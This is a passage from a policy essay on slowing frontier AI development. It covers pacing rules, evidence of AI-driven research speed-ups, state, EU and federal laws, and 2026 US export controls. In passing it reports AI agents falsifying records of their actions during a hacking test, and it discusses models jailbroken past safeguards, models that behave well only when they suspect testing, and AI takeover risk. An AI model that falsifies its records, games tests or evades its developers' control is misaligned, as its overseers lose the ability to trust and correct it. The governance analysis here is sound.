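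The trial could still be a useful rehearsal. To keep its promise, Anthropic must record which model does which work, and the same records would work for a wait of 90 days or nine months. AI Futures recommends piloting such rules now so effective versions are ready when a government needs them. If Anthropic published how it decided hard cases, other companies and regulators could learn from them. Otherwise, Häggström seems about right that the promise is almost worthless.

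Some of the disagreement has little to do with how long the wait should be. Häggström criticizes Anthropic for not adopting the longer wait alone, because he thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing, that careful development can make the risks very small. If Amodei is wrong about that, a longer wait would postpone the danger without removing much of it.

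### Four rules from the AI Futures Project

AI Futures has a clearer trigger for an aggressive slowdown, roughly the point at which AI fully automates software engineering, meaning that a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than give up AI. Members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether an aggressive slowdown would do much good now, but all favour trying a moderate one immediately.

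The group proposes four rules and assumes that the US government enforces them. A government could adopt the rules roughly in order, choosing either the second or the third.

| Rule | What it encourages developers to do | How developers might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones | Sell access to the models they already have | Generate training data in advance and save it for later |
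| Minimum shares of compute, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research | Earn revenue, and keep capability work out of the published share | Buy AI-generated data from a customer, or train on customers' activity |
| A lag: AI research may use only models trained at least nine months earlier | Release models to the public before using them for research | Disguise AI research as other work |
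| A ceiling on assessed risk, such as 1% existential risk per month | Choose safer methods, and slow down when the danger is high | Persuade or pressure the assessors |

The government could impose a pause simply by requiring companies to spend all their compute on running existing models for customers, which would leave none for training. AI Futures sees this as a stopgap until better rules are ready. Engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently in the meantime, so some of the delayed progress would come when the pause ended.

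**Compute shares.** The second rule lets a company use 5% of its compute to improve its models. AI Futures assumes that the published safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would, so the effective share is about 10%. Publication is meant to make cheating pointless, because a company that used its safety compute for capability research would pay for all of that research and share the results with its competitors.

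But companies may then keep their best code and newest methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, making the research less relevant to the models that matter. AI Futures would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies waste it, and raise it once the arrangement works. Auditors inside the companies would check the shares, although the group thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh.

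**The nine-month lag.** The third rule has the same form as Amodei's waiting period but lasts three to four and a half times as long. It would also delay the point at which an AI can sabotage research and align the next model to its own aims. Like an if-then commitment, it should appeal to sceptics, because a ban on using the newest models for AI research has little effect if AI contributes little to that research. If AI contributes a lot, the rule slows progress when progress is most dangerous. Rules on compute shares gain most of their time earlier, when models are weaker and the time is less valuable.

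AI Futures welcomes the incentive to release models before using them internally, because the public would learn earlier what AI can do. But encouraging early release is clearly wrong for a model that could help people build biological weapons, so the lag would need to be paired with a separate rule about misuse.

**The risk ceiling** is the group's favourite if a government can run it well. Outside assessors with an employee's level of access would estimate how much existential risk each company will create over the coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company could then lower its estimated risk by using a safer but ten times less efficient AI method, or by withdrawing a model it had caught misbehaving. The other rules reward neither choice. A company with a good safety case could also move faster.

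The drawback of a risk ceiling is that it depends entirely on the assessors' judgement. Companies would press them to report low risk estimates, and a hostile government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. With a compute limit, auditors can verify the share of compute used, and corruption is easier to spot because the rule is clear-cut. AI Futures also admits that a ceiling on near-term risk gives companies little reason to fund alignment research that pays off years later.

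### What 1% a month adds up to

AI Futures illustrates the ceiling with hypothetical numbers. At full speed, AI would take 1.5 years to go from automating all coding to outperforming the top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of AI irreversibly taking control during that period. The ceiling would reduce this chance to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the group says, that means an average risk of roughly 1% per company per month.

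At 1%, a company has a 99% chance of getting through any given month without a takeover. Three companies operating for 17 months make 3 × 17 = 51 such chances, so the probability of at least one takeover is

1 − 0.99^51 ≈ 0.40.

Over the full 18 months it is about 42%. Several assumptions hold this result in place:

- *How many companies there are.* With only one, the total over 17 months falls to about 16%.
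- *Whether they fail independently.* If all three companies shared the same flaws and always failed together, the total would also be about 16%.
- *Whether the assessors are right.* If the true risk is 2% a month when they report 1%, the total rises to about 64%.
- *How long the dangerous period lasts.* Every extra month at 1% adds risk.

The last assumption is a problem because a slowdown is supposed to lengthen the period. AI Futures thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, since China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Adding 12 months to the original 18 gives 90 company-months, which at 1% a month raises the total risk to about 60% (1 − 0.99^90). To keep the total at 40%, the average would have to fall to about 0.57% a month. The 1% figure therefore matches the 40% total only if the slowdown barely lengthens the period.

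AI Futures acknowledges that even 1% is enormously high by the standards of other industries. Per hour, it is nearly 14,000 times the limit US aviation guidance sets for a catastrophic aircraft failure, and the event would be far worse than a plane crash. The group chose the figure as an estimate of what the United States could achieve alone, not because it considers the risk acceptable. The government could tighten the ceiling if China adopted similar rules.

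Assessors would also have to be very precise to enforce the ceiling. A 75% risk over 18 months with three companies corresponds to about 2.5% per company per month. To tell a complying company from a racing one, assessors would have to distinguish a 1% risk from a 2.5% risk for a disaster that has never happened. They could more easily judge whether one method is safer than another, so the incentives might work even if nobody believed the absolute numbers.

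### Whether anyone can measure the speed-up

A rule that responds to self-improvement needs evidence that it is happening, and the leading developers' figures from autumn 2026 point in different directions.

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. Both statements could be true if progress would otherwise have slowed, because AI could then contribute a great deal while the overall rate stayed the same. That situation would not cross Anthropic's research threshold. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant something much weaker than AI building its successor alone, since people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from writing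 routine code upwards.

METR found that AI progress at Anthropic has accelerated. Its 11-week study included about 15 interviews and internal data on performance, compute and staffing (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's main estimate is that scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

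Anthropic's speedup may have a more ordinary explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited AI research assistants then, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's doubling about a year later looks similar, so it could come from the same one-off gain. METR saw private data that might rule this out, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from checking.

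The most dramatic figure comes from OpenAI's data on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is easier to picture. If a model has a perplexity of 3, its uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice among three equally likely options.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. With natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity rose from 2% to 14%. The change is large, particularly as standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown, but it does not mean that OpenAI's models are becoming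 more useful seven times as fast.

The new trend also rests on less than a year of data. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied all the research accumulated in that time at once, with spare compute available. If so, human researchers could have produced most of the jump.

If a backlog or a one-off gain explains the acceleration at OpenAI and Anthropic, progress should stop accelerating, because a backlog runs out and a one-off gain doesn't repeat. Self-improvement should instead make progress accelerate further. Several more generations of models would probably show which explanation is right, but a government that waited for them would be acting after the period it wanted to slow down had begun.

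Different measures of the same company's progress also conflict. OpenAI's loss breaks sharply from its earlier trend, but two broader capability indices do not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing more text as they work. The problem may get worse, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

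Pachocki nevertheless wants to use loss as a trigger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argues that it could inform safety standards shared by all developers. As Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a set milestone. This ties the end of a pause to progress on safety, which a 14-day wait does not do. Developers can also use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

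Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by sharing the company's loss curve but warned that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone would have treated the two models the same. It would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Developers could use the time below the limit to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the limit rose.

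Waiting periods also need a rule for existing models that improve through further training. Amodei's waiting period applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so somebody has to decide whether a gain like o3's is significant. Under the nine-month lag, a developer could keep improving an old model with reinforcement learning and claim it had finished training long ago, unless every substantial update restarted the nine months.

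## State, federal and European law: what legislators made the trigger

None of the proposed limits on self-improvement is law yet. Existing frontier AI laws mostly use a simpler trigger, which is training a model with more than a set amount of computing power. A developer that does so must publish its safety policy, describe each new model it releases and report serious incidents to a public office. It can usually keep training and selling the model while it meets these requirements.

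California acted first in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 now share most of SB 53's wording (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

| Law | Developers covered | Deadline for reporting incidents | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
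|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | None on safety grounds | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as New York | None on safety grounds | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the main duties a year later |
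| EU AI Act | Presumed above 10^25 operations | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The European Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal bill) | Above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for bigger companies | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model | Not law |

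### What counts as a catastrophe

The three states define catastrophic risk in the same way. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
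- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude losses that add up across separate incidents. If AI agents committed 10,000 separate thefts of $200,000 each, the losses would come to $2 billion, but no one theft would come near the threshold. The California text, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere and from lawful activity by the federal government.

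The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk without numbers, as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the European market because of the models' reach or their foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This could include harms that build up slowly. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is more specific and names four risks that developers who sign it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

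### What developers must report

Most of the incidents on the states' list involve actual harm. Developers must report stolen or altered model weights, or loss of control over a model, if someone dies or is injured as a result. They must also report any harm that occurs when a catastrophic risk materialises. Even if nobody is hurt, they must report a model that deceives them to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such deception and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

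In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents killed no one and did far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could apply. Some of the agents tried to falsify records of their actions during a test meant to measure hacking, not deception. A lawyer could argue that this made the incident reportable in California, or that it was not reportable because it did not show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so the public cannot find out from California whether OpenAI filed one. The first annual summary of reports, with the details anonymised, is due on 1 January 2027.

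Europe's Code sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. Signatories have 2 days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so they would not have helped with the Australian Medicare breach while OpenAI was unaware of it.

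A public office that receives reports from every developer can notice patterns that no single company sees. Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. But no state law requires a pause in response to a report, however alarming it is.

### Holding companies to their own promises

SB 53 could indirectly cause a slowdown. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and respond to them, and a developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law. If a developer promises in its framework to halt training when a model crosses a threshold, California can fine it for continuing.

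However, the company chooses what to promise and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The rule therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less, because a precise commitment to pause creates a legal risk that a promise to pause "when necessary" mostly avoids.

The fines are also small. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and only large developers can be fined. That is about 17.5 hours of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and about ten minutes for one that takes in $50 billion.

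Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the suspicions of California's attorney general. SB 53 partly addresses this by protecting safety employees who report a danger or a violation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* goes further by requiring large developers, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year who has access to unredacted documents and no financial interest in the company.

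That should make it much harder to ignore a published framework. But the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law, and a company with a weak framework can comply. Latham & Watkins also expect few firms to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors may lack AI safety expertise and safety researchers may lack auditing experience.

### How California and New York gave up the power to stop a release

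California's legislature had passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), before training a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. The bill would also have banned the release or use of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it would have created a state board to oversee frontier models.

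Newsom vetoed it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but has no ban on release. An intermediate draft included audits starting in 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the final version does not include them.

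New York followed a similar path after its legislature passed a ban. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of the model, except for research and testing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

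| Provision | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban |
| Court orders against a developer | The attorney general can seek one | No such provision |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Casualties in the definition of harm | 100 or more | More than 50 |
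| Small models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered if the computing cost more than $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
| A model acting on its own, without a user's request | Reportable if it shows an increased risk | Reportable only if it also meets the narrower definition used in California |

The casualty threshold became stricter, but almost all its consequences became milder. New York still forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact details, so the requirement is closer to registration than to licensing. A developer that operates without one owes $1,000 a day, plus any fees due.

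Hochul's reason for the changes was that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The ban was too vague for a developer to know in advance what risk a court would find unreasonable, and the developer might learn this only after spending heavily on training.

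But courts routinely apply standards of reasonableness to doctors, drivers and manufacturers. A vague rule also has an advantage when nobody knows how the harm will arise, because a legislature may not be able to write a precise one until after an accident. New York could have kept the ban and told its regulator to publish detailed tests for it. The final law lets the Department of Financial Services write rules, but mainly about reporting and publication.

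### The power Europe kept

The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, or to restrict its availability on the European market. The AI Act calls this a request, but a developer that ignores it can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

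The Commission can first evaluate the model, and it can open a discussion in which the developer can offer to reduce the risk. If the offer is good enough, the Commission can make it binding and close the case. The Act requires only that withdrawal be "necessary and appropriate". It sets no numerical threshold for withdrawal and no test for letting the model back on the market. Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission could enforce them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

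This power targets the European market, so it is much less useful against a model still in training in California. The Code of Practice covers more of a model's life. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers in advance, and to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest European regulation comes to an if-then commitment, and unlike a company's scaling policy, it is backed by a regulator.

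The developer still makes the first judgement about what is acceptable. It can also decline to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Meta did in 2025, and show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

### Why legislators use compute, and what it misses

All these laws use training compute to decide which models to cover. The reasons are in SB 53's criteria for updating its definitions. Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates, preferring definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply. Compute does well on all three criteria, while a test of dangerous capabilities fails the third because nobody can run it until the model exists.

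Two older models show how poorly compute can track ability. A common estimate of training compute is 6 × the number of parameters the model uses at each step × the number of tokens in its training text. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, used 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model, released in January 2025, on a base model that used 37 billion parameters at each step and 14.8 trillion tokens:

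6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24.

Llama 3.1's training compute is well above Europe's threshold. R1's base model used about a third of the threshold amount, and the later training that taught R1 to reason added comparatively little. Neither model comes close to the American threshold. Despite using less compute, R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics contest on which DeepSeek measured Llama 3.1 at 23.3%. Mathematical ability is not the same as danger, but someone worried about a model's ability to plan an attack should worry more about the one that reasons better.

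Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's output, makes the problem worse because the small model can gain abilities that took far more compute to create. New York's original bill covered distilled models for this reason. The Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as a systemic risk, using evidence such as its capabilities and number of users. The three states have no equivalent, though legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

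How much this matters depends on what crossing the threshold triggers. If a harmless model crosses it in California, the developer has to file some documents. The same error would do far more damage under a law that stopped every model above 10^26 operations. Compute is therefore a reasonable basis for deciding whom to inspect, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, but a poor one for deciding whom to stop. Neither use addresses dangerous models below the threshold.

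### Amodei's proposal to test AI like aircraft

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws were no longer enough. Anthropic had supported all three state laws, but Amodei now wanted the US government to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with technical tests before release and the power to block or reverse a release that fails to meet high safety standards.

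Under this proposal, a qualified outside body would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could accelerate the other three.

Compute would determine who is tested. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could then block a model only if the assessment showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas.

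Amodei takes the case against early regulation seriously. Regulators often lack the information to make good trade-offs, and a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. By this reasoning, a law written in 2023 or 2024 might have created useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Amodei thinks the evidence has since become clear, citing the cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview.

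This explains why Anthropic preferred disclosure at first, but it doesn't show that disclosure was the best choice, since governments could have begun setting up testing bodies in the meantime. The aviation comparison also overstates how well AI can be tested, because AI testers have little accident data and a model may behave well only because it suspects it is being tested.

Another objection is that officials could use the power to punish a company they dislike. To prevent this, Amodei would limit the power to the four risks and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The essay does not spell out those protections, which would matter a great deal because "unacceptable" leaves almost as much to judgement as New York's "unreasonable" did.

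The June proposal also applies only to releasing a model, so it would have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack a month later, which came mostly from an unreleased model. By November, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block training runs as well. The June proposal was made to Congress but had not been introduced as a bill.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a bill with a broader stopping power, the FRONTIER Act. Four colleagues from both parties joined them. In early September LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

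Most of the bill resembles the state laws. Every developer above 10^26 operations would have to publish reports on its models and report incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published framework and a yearly audit. Developers above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending would need continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation.

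The bill's list of incidents is broader than the states'. Unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control of a model would both be reportable even if they caused no injury. The bill does not define loss of control, but the phrase would very probably cover the July agents.

The main novelty is in section 8 of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The process would work like this:

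1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In an emergency the order can come first.
2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order based on written findings.
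4. A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.
5. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets the criteria written into it, or once the imminent risk is gone.

This includes all six parts of a trigger, which none of the state laws does. The release condition is particularly good because each order must state in advance what would end it. OpenAI never did this for Astra. An order would also cover later versions of the model and new models trained largely on its output, so a developer could not avoid the order by distilling the model. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

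It is less clear how easily the Secretary could use the power. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as only a foreseeable and material chance of contributing to disaster. On that reading, a model with Astra's cyber abilities and poor safeguards might qualify before it had done anything. A court might read "imminent" more narrowly, as the ordinary meaning suggests, to cover only an attack that is about to happen. Congress would do well to settle the question in the text.

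### Objections to the bill

**The Secretary may not learn of the danger in time.** Under the bill, a verification organisation that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the biggest developers are required to have one. Reports about other developers go to an official who has no explicit duty to pass them on, and the Secretary never has to act. The biggest developers do train most of the strongest models, and the Secretary can issue an order against any frontier developer without a referral, but someone would still have to bring the case to the Secretary's attention.

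**Officials could raise the compute threshold by regulation, but lowering it would take a new law.** Raising it would spare models that have become ordinary. The restriction on lowering it guards against an agency gradually extending its own reach, but it also prevents the agency from responding when better methods let developers build dangerous models with less compute, which is the error R1 illustrates.

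**It gives one politician too much power.** The Secretary serves the President and could use an order to hurt a company that had fallen out of favour. The bill requires written reasons, notice to Congress within three days and review by a federal court. But courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it. A company might therefore lose 45 days at a critical moment without a ruling.

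Section 8 would also be the only legal way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could no longer use laws written for other purposes to do this, as the administration did with export controls in June 2026. But if the Secretary refused to act, no other official could restrict a model on that ground.

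The bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, which make up most of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. Developers would have a single set of rules to follow, and the public would be protected by a federal power to order a stop, which no state has. If the federal government enforced the rules weakly, state attorneys general could seek penalties for reporting failures but could not issue emergency orders.

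The bill's list of subjects on which states may not legislate does not mention a plain ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. A court might decide that the bill as a whole rules out such a ban. Otherwise, Congress would override the disclosure laws that California and New York passed but leave both states free to enact the bans they dropped.

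## US executive action in 2026: withdrawals without a published list

No US statute explicitly gives federal officials the power to stop a dangerous frontier model. The FRONTIER Act would, but it is still a bill. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted two companies' models anyway, using export controls against Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and asking OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

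| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 June | 26 June |
| Legal authority | Two export-control provisions | None cited; a request |
| Government's stated reason | Possible use by foreign military intelligence | None reported |
| Evidence the government published | None | None reported |
| Known change before the end | A new classifier against one technique | None reported |
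| End | 30 June, with a partial exemption on 26 June | 8 July |

### The order of 2 June

Ten days before the first restriction, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promised a voluntary system for giving the government early access to frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reprints the order with comments from researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Trump gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. An earlier draft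 had allowed 90 days. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, reportedly got that draft scrapped by warning that it would slow the race with China.

The order expressly did not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It also did not specify what would happen if the tests found something alarming or if a developer disputed the NSA's decision. James Sanders of CNAS pointed out that it covered only cyber risks, and that limiting it to models meant for outside release might encourage developers to keep more models for internal use.

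### The letter to Anthropic

On 12 June the agencies had not yet written the framework. At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes Fable 5 as the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. The rule applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everybody.

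The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions as the legal basis. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

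Commerce fairly often sends private letters like this one, usually about sales of chips to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). But Mayer Brown considers it new for Commerce to control an AI model at all, and to treat remote use of one as an export. The department's published opinions had said for years that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to cover it. A licence requirement for every foreigner, whatever their country or purpose, also had no precedent. One customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government withdrew the letter within three weeks, which left a court with much less to decide.

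Lutnick named a danger in the letter but gave no evidence for it. Officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause seems to have been another company's claim that it had jailbroken Mythos. 9to5Mac, citing Axios, adds that officials had already tried and failed to stop Anthropic from releasing the model. Anthropic later referred to a report from Amazon.

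Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that Anthropic said other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic argued that recalling models for faults this small would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

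Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, and the government has published nothing that could be used to check the company's account. Anthropic's argument also covers only the flaws that the technique found. A list of minor bugs would not reassure an official who feared that the same technique would unlock the rest of Mythos's hacking ability, though testers could have checked directly whether it would.

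The fullest official explanation came in July from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member of Congress asked him about a *Wall Street Journal* story that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House before the letter. Kessler would not confirm or deny the story, but said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing office. He also said no other department had needed to approve the letter.

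### What changed before the models came back

Mythos 5 returned first, but only for some users. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model, but not for Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. Anthropic had promised, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks, according to DW. It had also trained a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8.

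The classifier is the only specific technical change on record, and it seems unlikely to have mattered much. According to Anthropic, as reported by Free Press Journal, CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the old safeguards, one narrow gap in them was a weak reason for a worldwide withdrawal. Anthropic also expects people to find broader jailbreaks eventually, and no outsider can tell which ones would bring the controls back.

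The letter did not restrict training. It cut off Anthropic's foreign employees' access to both models, which may have slowed some research at the company, but only as a side effect of export law.

### GPT-5.6 and the argument about licensing

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still offline. It had shown the model to officials beforehand, and at their request it limited initial access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone that day. The company described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases. Twelve days later, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider release.

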